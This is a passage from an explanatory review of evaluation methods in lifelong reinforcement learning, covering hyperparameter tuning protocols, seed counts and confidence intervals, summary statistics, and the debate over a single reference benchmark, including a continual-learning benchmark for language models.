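Before an experiment, researchers choose a method's *hyperparameters*, the settings that training does not adjust. Examples are the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and the exploration rate, which controls how often the agent tries a random action. DQN has more than 14 hyperparameters. Researchers usually run the full experiment with many combinations of values and report results for the best one.

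Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, argue that tuning an agent over its whole lifetime defeats the purpose of lifelong learning. An agent that controls a water treatment plant has only one lifetime, so its designer cannot run it for years, see which learning rate worked best, and start again.

The best strength for EWC's penalty depends on how many tasks follow the first and how much they conflict with it. A researcher who tries several strengths on all 20 tasks and keeps the best one has used tasks 2 to 20 to prepare the agent for task 1.

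Wołczyk and colleagues tuned every method on Continual World for final average performance. This gave all the methods information about later tasks, but some can benefit from it more than others. Even without tuning, PackNet requires the number of tasks in advance because it reserves a fixed share of the network for each one.

### Tuning on a small part of the lifetime

Mesbahi and colleagues propose *k-percent tuning*. In an experiment of n steps, the designer may test settings only in runs of kn/100 steps. The designer then fixes the best settings and trains new agents with them for all n steps.

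One experiment tested the effect of tuning on a small part of a run, using DQN on Catch, a game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch falling objects. Two entries in the observation swapped places every 10,000 steps. The full run lasted 10 million steps and contained about 1,000 swaps, but tuning on 1% of it covered only about ten. This tuning selected a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate selected by tuning on the full run. Agents with the higher rate learned quickly and then collapsed, but the short tuning period favored fast learning and ended before the collapse.

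DQN's performance also collapsed on a version of CartPole whose rules never changed, so changing tasks cannot fully explain the collapse. Performance on both problems improved as Mesbahi and colleagues raised k towards 100.

Mesbahi and colleagues' test with SAC is closer to a task sequence. A simulated four-legged robot had to walk for the first half of the experiment and gallop at a higher speed for the second. They tuned SAC on a short stretch of walking. With the tuned settings, the robot learned to walk sooner than with SAC's defaults, but after the switch to galloping its performance dropped and it learned almost nothing.

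Techniques for preserving plasticity often helped, but none was best in every environment. Pulling the weights back towards their starting values worked best in Jelly Bean World, a grid world where the rewards of some items swap every 150,000 steps, but it made SAC worse on the robot. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within each layer, gave the most consistent results on CartPole, but in Jelly Bean World it did worse than the other techniques and sometimes worse than plain DQN.

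In *Position*, a later version of the work, Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2025) report that all the algorithms did equally well when tuned over the whole lifetime. When tuning was limited to a fraction of the lifetime, algorithms designed for continual learning beat the standard ones. Whether these algorithms appear to be an improvement can therefore depend on how much of the lifetime was used for tuning.

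In a sequence with separate tasks, k should be large enough to include a task change. In CW20, 1% of training is 200,000 steps, a fifth of the first task, which is too early to observe any forgetting. A designer needs at least two tasks, or 10% of the sequence, to see what a penalty on weight changes does. Even then, the designer learns little about protecting 19 tasks at once. Mesbahi and colleagues suggest choosing k so that the agent encounters some of the task changes but not all of them.

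### Tuning on other tasks

Another option is to tune on a full sequence and test on a different one. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, describe a protocol for this with two phases:

1. In the tuning phase, the experimenter draws 30 random combinations of settings, trains the method with each on five random class orders, and keeps the best combination.
2. In the evaluation phase, the experimenter trains the method with those settings on a new sequence. It has the same number of tasks and the same number of classes per task, but different images. The score is again an average over five orders.

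In one test, Cha and Cho drew two non-overlapping sets of 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They divided each set into ten tasks, tuned on the first set and evaluated on the second. They also used less similar pairs of collections, because a designer cannot always predict what the real tasks will look like.

In the tuning phase, newer methods generally did better than older ones, as their published results would suggest. But in more than 8,000 experiments with the full protocol, most of the leading methods failed to match their reported performance, and the newest fell short most clearly. The change of images might explain some of the shortfall, but there is no obvious reason it would affect the newest methods most. A more likely explanation is that their developers had fitted the settings to familiar benchmarks.

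These were image-classification experiments, but the protocol also suits adjustable environments. An experimenter could tune on a CT-graph sequence with one set of images and one order of goals, then test with new images and a new order while keeping the depth and the number of tasks the same. Continual World allows fewer such changes because its set of tasks is fixed.

The protocol is demanding because good settings for one task can be bad for another. Mohamed and colleagues tuned DQN, PPO and SAC separately on each of AgarCL's small pellet-collecting games, then tried the settings on other games. DQN's performance hardly changed, while PPO's often collapsed. SAC sometimes did better on a game with settings tuned for a different one than with settings tuned for that game.

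This could not have happened if the search had found SAC's best settings for each game. Mohamed and colleagues note that they had the compute for only three seeds per combination, "which is certainly not enough for an accurate estimate". The listed values for SAC make 108 combinations, so with three runs of each, part of the winner's lead is probably luck. Mohamed and colleagues ran the winning settings ten more times, which gives a fair score for those settings but cannot recover a better combination that was rejected after three unlucky runs.

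All three algorithms played the full game with settings borrowed from a shorter game, because tuning for the full game's 160 million frames would have favoured agents suited to that length. None of them learned the full game. PPO does especially badly with borrowed settings, so its failure may be weaker evidence against the algorithm than it seems.

### Unequal effort

Researchers often tune their own method carefully but run older methods with published settings. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) gives an example from a version of the Atari test that allows little training. SimPLe's developers reported that their method outperformed Rainbow, an extended version of DQN. Another team then tuned Rainbow properly and found it significantly stronger.

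*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this problem. Omi and colleagues trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, trying about 200 combinations of settings for most pairs of algorithm and dataset. Each policy learned offline, from the recorded behaviour in a single dataset.

They compared their tuned policies with reference runs that used the original code and, where possible, its authors' recommended settings. On the same 49 datasets, the algorithm BCQ scored higher than IQL in the reference runs but lower after tuning, by two different summary scores.

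Tuning also improved simple baselines. Behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions, had often ranked near the bottom in earlier comparisons. After tuning, it ranked around the middle on continuous-control tasks and second on Atari, behind a variant that copies only part of the data. Fine-tuning is a similar baseline in lifelong reinforcement learning, so it should get as large a tuning search as the method meant to outperform it.

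A team cannot tell from its own scores when it has tuned enough. On continuous control tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 hyperparameter combinations, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. On Atari, the ranking settled within 10 to 25 combinations, while the best scores kept rising.

Omi and colleagues also found that scores varied more between combinations of settings than between seeds in 92% of 731 algorithm-dataset pairs, or 83% after they removed outliers. Among the best quarter of combinations, settings and seeds had about equal effects. Running more seeds therefore cannot make up for a poor search over settings, but after a good search, seeds affect scores about as much as the remaining differences in settings. The exact percentages may not apply to agents that explore, because exploration adds randomness.

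### Which layers can change

Researchers also choose which parts of the network to train. In *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026) varied this choice in supervised image classification. They tested five methods, including online EWC, on a ResNet-18, which has eight blocks of layers. In different runs, they trained the last one, two, three or six blocks, or all eight, and kept the others frozen at their random starting values.

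Iordache and colleagues used five image datasets. CIFAR-100 had ten tasks of ten classes each, and four collections of small greyscale images in the style of the MNIST handwritten digits each had five tasks of two classes. They trained every method at every depth on the same 11 task orders, then ranked the methods by final average accuracy and compared the rankings between depths.

Rankings were compared using *Kendall's τ*, which is the number of pairs of methods that keep their order minus the number that swap places, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. The average τ between depths ranged from 0.49 to 0.79, depending on the dataset. Five methods make ten pairs, so on average between one and three pairs swapped places. Rankings differed most between the shallowest and the deepest training.

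In Iordache and colleagues' explanation, freezing a layer blocks both the updates that would help the network learn the new task and those the method would use to protect the old ones. Methods protect old tasks in different ways, so freezing helps or hurts them by different amounts.

Iordache and colleagues kept the same settings at every depth, which they acknowledge is a weakness. A penalty strength that suits a network with one trainable block may be wrong for a network with eight, so some of the reversals may come from tuning. Some would also appear between two sets of runs at the same depth, especially where methods score almost the same.

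The study does not show how large the effect would be in reinforcement learning, but choices of this kind do matter there. On Continual World, EWC did much worse when its penalty covered SAC's critic as well as its actor.

### Does the order of the tasks change the winner?

Liu and colleagues tested task order on LIBERO, where robots learn by imitation. They trained the same network with two methods, replay and PackNet, in five task orders. Both methods' scores varied with the order, and the differences were statistically significant for PackNet. They do not report that the ranking of the two methods changed. An order that is hard for every method lowers all the scores without changing the ranking.

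Evidence from Continual World also suggests that rankings are stable. Wołczyk and colleagues repeated their tests with a different task order and with a longer sequence of 30 tasks, and concluded that "these experiments do not alter our findings". PackNet stayed ahead of EWC on the 30 tasks.

The result from the alternative task order is reassuring for large differences between methods, though one alternative order is a small sample. PackNet led EWC by 20 percentage points on CW20, and a change of task order would have to favour EWC heavily to close that gap. MAS and VCL were only 3 points apart, so their ranking is much less secure.

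Task order can interact with other experimental choices. On one of Iordache and colleagues' datasets, the ranking of methods was fairly stable across depths for some task orders and changed a great deal for others. An experimenter who tested a single order could have concluded either that depth has little effect on the ranking or that it has a large one.

As a precaution, an experimenter can give each seed its own task order and use the same set of orders for every method. The average then covers many orders without extra runs, and the experimenter can compare two methods order by order. However, the spread between runs then reflects both task order and chance, and separating the two requires several seeds for at least some of the orders.

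### Why three to five runs are too few

Two runs of the same method differ because the starting weights, the exploration and often the environment are random. An average over three runs is therefore only a rough estimate of how well the method usually does.

On LIBERO's object suite, for example, Liu and colleagues' overall score averages a robot's success on each task, both while it learns the task and after it learns each later one. With three seeds per method, PackNet scored 0.60 (standard error 0.05) and replay scored 0.44 (standard error 0.06). The 95% confidence interval for the gap of 0.16 runs from −0.06 to 0.38 (using a t-interval for groups with unequal variances), so the data are compatible with anything from a small advantage for replay to a very large one for PackNet.

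The table shows what the interval would be with more runs if the averages and the spread between runs stayed the same.

| Runs per method | 95% interval for a gap of 0.16 |
|---|---|
| 3 | −0.06 to 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.02 to 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.07 to 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.10 to 0.22 |

Five runs would be just enough to show that PackNet is ahead, but not to show by how much. If the gap were half as large, it would take about 13 runs per method to rule out a gap of zero. Fewer runs are enough when results vary less between runs. On LIBERO's suite of tasks with different goals, PackNet scored 0.75 and replay scored 0.49, with standard errors of at most 0.02, so three seeds leave little doubt that PackNet is ahead.

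Ranking several methods takes more evidence than comparing two. Ranking five methods involves ten pairwise comparisons. If all five were equally good and the comparisons were independent, testing each pair at a 5% error rate would produce at least one false difference about 40% of the time. The true figure is somewhat lower because each method appears in several pairs, but it is still far above 5%.

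### Better summaries

Omi and colleagues summarise results with two measures, following advice that Agarwal and colleagues published in 2021 in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. The *interquartile mean* leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The *optimality gap* is the average shortfall from a target γ:

OG = (1/n) Σ max(γ − xᵢ, 0),

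where x₁ to xₙ are the scores. A score above the target counts as zero shortfall, so a brilliant result on one task cannot hide failures on others.

Suppose a method's scores on eight tasks are 0.1, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 3.0, where 1 is expert level. The ordinary mean of 0.91 suggests near-expert performance, although the method reached expert level on only one task. The interquartile mean is 0.70 and the optimality gap is 0.34.

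The interquartile mean can also hide what a lifelong-learning experiment is meant to find. For the agent described earlier, which scored 0.2 for forward transfer on 19 tasks and −9 on the twentieth, the interquartile mean is 0.2. This describes the typical task better than the ordinary mean does, but it does not reflect the failure on the twentieth task, so a paper that uses it should also report the score for each task.

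Each summary needs a confidence interval. Castro uses a *stratified bootstrap*, which draws runs at random with replacement, separately for each game, and recalculates the summary. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

When bootstrapping results from a task sequence, the experimenter should resample whole runs, because the scores within a run depend on one another. In a run of 20 tasks, learning the third task badly can affect the next 17. Treating three such runs as 60 independent results would make the confidence interval much too narrow. The bootstrap also needs a reasonable number of runs. With only three, there are ten different samples to draw, and none of them can contain a worse run than the worst one observed.

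### The case against a single ranking

Castro argues that the choice of games matters as well as the choice of average. He compared DQN and Rainbow on several groups of Atari games, using the interquartile mean and five seeds per game, and found that which algorithm did better, and by how much, depended on the group. Omi and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. They drew random groups from their 57 continuous-control datasets and checked whether the overall winner still came first. Another algorithm came first on both summary scores about 25% of the time with groups of ten datasets, and about 15% of the time with groups of 20.

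Part of Castro's explanation is the "formalism-implementation gap" of his title. Researchers describe an algorithm in terms of an abstract MDP but test it in software that involves many additional design choices. For example, two popular Atari libraries end an episode by default when the player loses a life, while two others continue it. Castro found that this setting can greatly change DQN's scores. If small choices like this matter, an average over games is weak evidence that one algorithm is better in general.

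He recommends using separate games for tuning and evaluation, and analysing the results game by game. Researchers should ask which games showed gains, whether those games have something in common, and whether the pattern holds under different settings. They should also match an experiment's length to the question it is meant to answer, a point he takes from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) by Patterson and colleagues.

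The advice fits task sequences well, but results for single tasks are noisier than averages. Someone who looks through 20 single-task results will probably find a few striking differences that are due to chance. Someone who has to choose one method for a robot also needs an overall comparison, with an interval around it.

Per-task results are therefore most useful for suggesting hypotheses to test on new data. If a method seems to fail whenever the first turn changes, an experimenter with a CT-graph can generate several new sequences with that change and several without it, and see whether the method fails again.

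## Why is there no single reference benchmark, and would one help?

Researchers have complained about the lack of a common benchmark since at least 2017, and they have usually responded by building a new one. One reason there is still no standard is that long task sequences take a lot of compute to run. Researchers also disagree about what a lifelong learner should have to do, so one group's benchmark can seem to another to test the wrong thing.

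### The same complaint, from 2017 to 2026

By 2017, Atari games had become the usual test for learning several tasks with discrete actions. For continuous actions, such as those of a simulated walking robot, each team used its own environments. Henderson, Chang and colleagues (2017) noted this in *Benchmark Environments for Multitask Learning in Continuous Domains* and offered a common set of more than 50 variations on existing simulated robots. Some changed gravity, from half to one and a half times normal. Others made a body part 25% larger or smaller, or put a wall in the robot's path.

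Their own baseline results show how much would have depended on which variations people picked. They trained one policy on five levels of gravity in sequence, then tested it on all five. The final policy earned 39% of the average reward of policies trained on a single level for a one-legged hopper, and 132% for a two-legged walker. The same changes in gravity therefore look like severe forgetting in the hopper and successful transfer in the walker. This contrast is only suggestive, because the figures appear to come from one training run per robot and the final policy had five times as much training as each single-level policy.

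Four years later, Wołczyk and colleagues wrote that the field still had no widely accepted benchmark, and they built Continual World to fill the gap. They objected to most earlier tests, noting that ten Atari games typically took 100 million steps or more, that a StarCraft campaign of 11 tasks often needed over a billion frames, and that one set of 3D mazes changed only in appearance. They also listed Continual World's own limits, including small observations, reliance on one learning algorithm and only ten different tasks.

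When Denker and Gepperth introduced CRoSS in 2026, they made some of the same criticisms of Continual World. They also wrote that its tasks "do not really require learning in the first place", because inverse kinematics could control the arm directly. Inverse kinematics calculates the joint angles that put a robot's hand at a chosen point.

This objection is weaker than the one about small observations. Inverse kinematics can work out how to move an arm to a point, but not which points the arm must pass through to pull a stick or unplug a peg. The objection applies better to CRoSS's own high-level reaching tasks, where the whole task is to move the hand to a point and the software uses inverse kinematics to carry out each move. An engineer could write down the solution to any CT-graph too, but CT-graphs still expose forgetting. Denker and Gepperth also say that Continual World has no real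 physics engine, but Wołczyk and colleagues report using one, MuJoCo.

CRoSS added more configurations. Each of its two wheeled-robot benchmarks has three difficulty settings, so a result "on CRoSS" could come from any of them. In the object-pushing benchmark, the robot sees camera images by default. In the simplified setting, it instead receives a small grid of pixels that directly encodes properties such as the object's colour and distance. The easiest setting keeps this grid and limits the robot to choosing between "stop" and "go" while a fixed program steers.

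Two recent reviews compare existing tests. Pan and colleagues cover seven benchmarks and conclude that there is "no single ideal benchmark". Meinert and colleagues cover 19 tests, some designed for other purposes. Only Continual World, CORA and COOM appear in both reviews' comparison tables, and neither includes the CT-graph, LIBERO or CRoSS.

A count of how often new papers test on the same benchmark would be more informative, but none seems to have been published. In the results described earlier, which are a small sample, no two of the recent methods that choose what to reuse by measuring task similarity were tested on the same benchmark. FAST was tested on driving and racing tasks, the method that uses language models to judge similarity was tested on MiniHack, and AMSC was tested on the CT-graph, MiniGrid and Continual World.

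People also keep introducing new benchmarks. *Beyond Forgetting* (August 2026) introduced Continual Reasoning Gym, which is for language models that learn a sequence of reasoning tasks by reinforcement learning, with a program checking their answers. The paper's comparison table lists four features, and Continual Reasoning Gym has all of them while Continual World has two. A table like this can justify almost any new benchmark, because existing benchmarks always lack some combination of features.

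### What counts as lifelong learning?

Pan and colleagues sort the field's experiments into four scenarios, which differ in what changes between tasks, which tasks the experimenter tests the agent on, and whether the agent has access to the task's identity.

| Scenario | Change between tasks | Tested on | Task identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong adaptation | Any | The newest task only | Not a defining feature |
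| Non-stationarity learning | Rewards or transitions | All tasks | Known |
| Task-incremental learning | Rewards and transitions | All tasks | Known |
| Task-agnostic learning | Any | All tasks | Unknown |

An agent that forgets everything can still do well in the first scenario. Moving the goal in a CT-graph belongs to the second scenario if the agent knows the task, and Continual World belongs to the third. Some researchers accept only experiments with hidden task boundaries as continual reinforcement learning and call the rest "semi-continual". A reference benchmark would have to cover either one of these scenarios or several, and if it covered several, it would no longer give a single ranking.

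Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, use an even stricter definition, under which a problem counts as continual reinforcement learning only if the best agents never stop learning. CW20 probably doesn't qualify, because a large enough network could learn its ten tasks and then stop learning without losing anything. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that whether a problem qualifies depends on which policies an agent can represent.

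They also describe change caused by the agent's own behaviour, which a fixed task sequence leaves out. When the matching system at Lyft, a ride-hailing company, sends a driver to a passenger, the driver's move changes which matches are possible next. In Continual World, the agent's actions on one task don't affect what the next task will be.

Behdin and colleagues call the lack of benchmarks one of the main barriers to research on the problem. They want a simulated world so rich that a larger network always does better, because no agent could finish learning it. Such a world might have no list of tasks to retest, so the usual forgetting score would not apply. People who want this test and people who want a better Continual World are therefore unlikely to agree on one benchmark, however good it is.

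### Ten requirements and a world without resets

In October 2026, Meinert and colleagues set out ten properties that they want in an agent that learns throughout its life. One concerns the conditions of the test, three concern the design of the system, and six concern behaviour:

- **Conditions:** the agent gets no task labels or boundaries, lives one life without resets and keeps learning throughout
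- **System:** it works within fixed limits on storage, model size and computation; it organises its computation in levels and uses more for harder problems; and it controls what it senses
- **Behaviour:** it keeps old skills while learning new ones; remembers over long periods and links actions to delayed effects; learns things before they bring any reward; predicts the consequences of its actions; weighs delays, goals and risks; and coordinates several plans at once

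They call the list opinionated and do not present it as a definition. An earlier list by Schwarz and colleagues had five items, and one by Khetarpal and colleagues had seven.

Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation that shows all ten properties in one agent. Continual World, CORA and COOM measure retention and transfer, but they reset the environment after every episode, which removes the consequences of the agent's mistakes. Other tests are narrower. One set of T-mazes tests separately whether an agent remembers an early observation and whether it recognises that an early action led to a later reward. LoCA changes the reward in one place and checks whether the agent corrects the predictions this affects without losing the rest. If different agents pass these tests, adding up their scores would not show that one agent could pass them all.

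They propose instead a small game in which several of the behavioural abilities matter at once. The agent moves around an endless grid, sees the 25 × 25 cells around it, and can carry one item. It has to eat beans to keep itself fed and watered. A colour always stands for the same flavour, but one flavour can have different colours in different regions. Salty beans make the agent thirsty only after a delay.

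Bands of blue light also sweep slowly across the grid, and the agent earns a reward at every step for the light where it stands. At position x and time t, this reward is

½[1 + cos(k·x + ωt)],

where k sets the direction and spacing of the bands and ω sets how fast they pass. An agent that stays in one place averages 0.5 over a full cycle, while one that keeps up with a bright band earns close to 1. Following the light therefore pays about twice as well as standing still, but the agent sometimes has to leave it to find food or water. The game never resets, and Meinert and colleagues propose a separate measurement for each ability instead of a total score.

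So far, the game is a playable illustration with a proposed protocol. Meinert and colleagues leave evaluation software and comparisons between agents to future work. The basic game does not directly test whether an agent can revise its predictions when the world's rules change. Five of the nine authors work for FractalBrain, a London company that hosts the game on its website, so it would be useful for other groups to test both the game and the list of requirements before anyone treats them as a standard.

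### Cost and choice

A CW20 run takes about 100 hours on an eight-core computer. Eight methods with 20 runs each would take about 16,000 hours, or nearly two years on one machine, before any tuning. Separate runs can be done in parallel, but the tasks within a run must be trained in order because each starts from the network trained on the previous one.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, argue that rigorous performance comparisons often require too much computation even in ordinary reinforcement learning, and recommend supplementing them with a different kind of experiment. A team without enough compute for 20 runs of a 20-task sequence has to shorten the sequence, use fewer runs or find an environment that needs less compute. Each choice makes its results harder to compare with those of other teams.

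Habit and self-interest probably contribute too. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) write that researchers in fields without a standard benchmark often report only the tests on which their method does well, sometimes to avoid bad reviews. In an adjustable environment, a team can do this without noticing, because if it develops a method on CT-graphs of increasing depth, it will naturally report results on those.

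### The case for one reference

A common test would let a new method's developers compare their score with earlier ones without rerunning every competing method. The record of past scores would also make a weak baseline easier to notice. Dehghani and colleagues cite information retrieval, the study of search systems, where researchers failed to compare new methods with the strongest old ones. According to an earlier analysis, this caused a decade of stagnation.

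They also warn that a field without a common test can appear to make progress when it isn't, because researchers end up fitting the experiment to the model. In recommender systems, for example, teams split the same popular datasets differently and score them with different metrics. In one case, methods swapped ranks when the metric changed.

Even a well-known benchmark does not guarantee comparable results. Hundreds of papers have used the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard collection of Atari games, and Dehghani and colleagues list many differences in how they used it. Some papers tested on 49 games and others on 57. Some evaluated the agent every 200,000 frames and others every million. Some used one group of settings for the whole collection, while others tuned them for each game. EWC's conflicting results on Continual World's ten tasks also come from differences in configuration.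 A reference benchmark would make results directly comparable only if it fixed the whole configuration and researchers stuck to it.

### The case against one reference

The choice of tasks can decide which method ranks first, and a field that adopts one benchmark makes that choice for everyone. Dehghani and colleagues showed the effect of task choice with SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. They ranked more than 55 models by their scores on each of the 70 possible groups of four tasks, and six different models came first in at least one group.

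They found similar disagreement in RL Unplugged, where agents learn from recorded data. Rankings of seven algorithms on a single Atari game and on all 46 games had an average Kendall's τ of about 0.49, so roughly five of the 21 pairs of algorithms changed places. The average τ was similar for nine control tasks, at 0.54.

The main danger of a single benchmark for lifelong reinforcement learning is that researchers would treat one pattern of task similarity as representative of all others. ClonEx-SAC, which uses the best of its old policies to explore a new task, owes its high transfer score to CW20, where every task appears twice. Pan and colleagues note that it is especially good at transfer when tasks recur. This ability is useful for a robot that returns to old jobs, but if CW20 were the only test, researchers might focus on recognising exact repeats and neglect tasks that share only a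 few steps.

Something like this may have happened with GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor. Dehghani and colleagues note that seven of its eight tasks involve comparing pieces of text, which suits one family of networks, the transformers. Reviewers came to expect GLUE results anyway, and researchers shared lists of tricks for it. A new approach then had to compete with methods that had been adjusted to the benchmark for years.

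It is less clear how much methods overfit to a popular test. Dehghani and colleagues cite studies that made new test sets for well-known image collections and found less overfitting than theory suggested was possible. Those results may be too reassuring for lifelong reinforcement learning, because image benchmarks at least keep training and test pictures apart, whereas researchers commonly tune and score a lifelong learner on the same tasks. When Cha and Cho used separate tasks for tuning and scoring in image classification, the newest methods' performance fell the most.

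One fixed test would be a good way to check that a method works at all and that a team has run it properly, but not to decide which method is best, because the answer depends on the pattern of similarity between tasks that the test's designers chose.

### Presets, shared metrics and similarity curves

A less drastic option is to fix a few presets within an adjustable family. The CT-graph already has five, but they specify only the graph and its images. Two teams could use the same preset, such as CT-FO-B1, and still choose different goals, training lengths and scoring formulas. The CT8 and CT12 sequences do not match any of the five presets.

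CW10 and CW20 are closer to what is needed. They fix the tasks, the task order and the number of steps, and their developers published code for seven methods. Dehghani and colleagues recommend that a benchmark's instructions also specify exactly how to run and report the test, and suggest a limit on tuning. A CT-graph preset with all of this would be easy to define. The main difficulty would be persuading people to use it when another configuration makes their method look better.

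Generated tasks protect against overfitting in a way that a fixed catalogue does not. The organisers could publish the rules and some practice sequences but keep the seeds for the final test private. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, already does roughly this. According to Meinert and colleagues, its public and private games share a format and scoring rules, but players do not know the private games in advance.

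Chen, Liao and colleagues (2025) go further in *CLDyB* and propose replacing static tests with dynamic ones for systems that start from a pre-trained network. They worry that the huge datasets used for pre-training may already contain the test material, and that fixed tests are too simple. But scores from different versions of a changing test are not directly comparable, so someone has to rerun the older methods each time, which is the work a common benchmark was supposed to save.

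Another option is to let everyone keep their own environment and standardise the metrics, as the Lifelong Learning Machines programme tried to do. This would at least remove some confusion. Pan and colleagues' table uses the label FT for forward transfer in both Continual World and CORA, although the two formulas measure different things. Their version of the Continual World formula also leaves out the first task and divides by N − 1, while the original, by Wołczyk and colleagues, includes it and divides by N. With scores of 0, 0.3 and 0.3 on three tasks, the original gives 0.2 and the new version gives 0.3. Over 20 tasks, the difference would usually be small.

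Tests that use the same formulas are still not equivalent, because the same transfer score is less impressive when the tasks have more in common. Shared metrics work better as a profile of one agent. A possible model is *bsuite*, a collection of small experiments for ordinary reinforcement learning. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how *bsuite* separately tests basic learning, exploration, memory, credit assignment and the handling of noisy or rescaled rewards. Separate results let a reader see what an agent is bad at, which an overall score would hide.

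The most informative option for families of related tasks is to run each method at several levels of task similarity and plot its transfer and forgetting at each level, instead of reporting a single score. Suppose method A's transfer falls steadily from 0.6 on almost identical tasks to 0 on unrelated ones, while method B scores 0.3 throughout. Both average 0.3, but a benchmark of closely related tasks would rank A first and a benchmark of unrelated tasks would rank B first. The curves would show that both rankings are right and at what level of similarity B overtakes A.

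Producing curves takes more runs, but a small environment can keep the total training manageable. CT8 takes about 820,000 training steps, so five such sequences would take about 4.1 million. That is about a fifth of the steps in one CW20 run, though the time saved also depends on how long each step takes.

The horizontal axis, task similarity, is a bigger problem. Two shared turns in a CT-graph, two shared parts in CompoSuite and two shared tracks in CRoSS are not the same amount of similarity, and there is no way to convert between them. Difficulty also has to stay constant along the curve. Curves can therefore compare methods within a family but cannot put several families on one scale. If method A's advantage over method B disappeared at low similarity in two quite different families, that would still be much better evidence of a general pattern than a win on either benchmark alone.

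### A test for frontier AI systems

Researchers working on large language models now also complain about missing benchmarks. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) write in *Continual Learning Bench* that "no high-quality benchmark exists to evaluate" continual learning. Their benchmark, released in June 2026, has six sequences of problems in areas such as software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. The problems in each sequence share a hidden structure that a system can discover only through experience. Snorkel AI (2026), which helped develop the benchmark, says the question is whether, by the tenth problem, "any of the first nine" helped.

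In one sequence, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. The system may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more reward for using fewer, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, which makes some of that knowledge outdated.

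Asawa and colleagues run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every problem. They then calculate the normalised gain,

(r₁ − r₀) / (r_max − r₀),

where r₁ is the average reward with experience, r₀ is the average without it, and r_max is the highest possible average. This has the same form as Continual World's forward transfer, with the system's own fresh start as the reference. A strong model that learns nothing from the sequence therefore gets no credit for its strength.

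The best of the 12 systems tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in view, had a gain of 25.4%. More elaborate memory systems mostly did worse. With GPT-5.4, for instance, keeping the full history gave a gain of 20.1%, compared with 8.6% for ACE, which maintains a set of lessons and cost the most to run. Another memory system, Mem0, matched the full history with a gain of 20.2% but had a lower overall reward. The results for both were noisy.

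The fresh-start comparison is useful beyond language models because it removes the effect of a system's general ability without requiring a different agent as the reference. Otherwise, the benchmark just adds another test. Its sequences all contain something to reuse, but experimenters cannot control how much. The systems in the first evaluation kept their network weights fixed and learned by storing information in their context or in notes. Meinert and colleagues do not count temporary context in a frozen model as continual learning. Methods such as EWC and PackNet, which protect weights during training, have no reported scores on the benchmark, so it cannot yet connect the two lines of research.

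The name can also cause confusion, because Asawa and colleagues shorten it to CL-Bench, while Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page reports results from a different benchmark. That benchmark has 1,899 tasks, each testing whether a model can learn something new from material it is given. A model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion.
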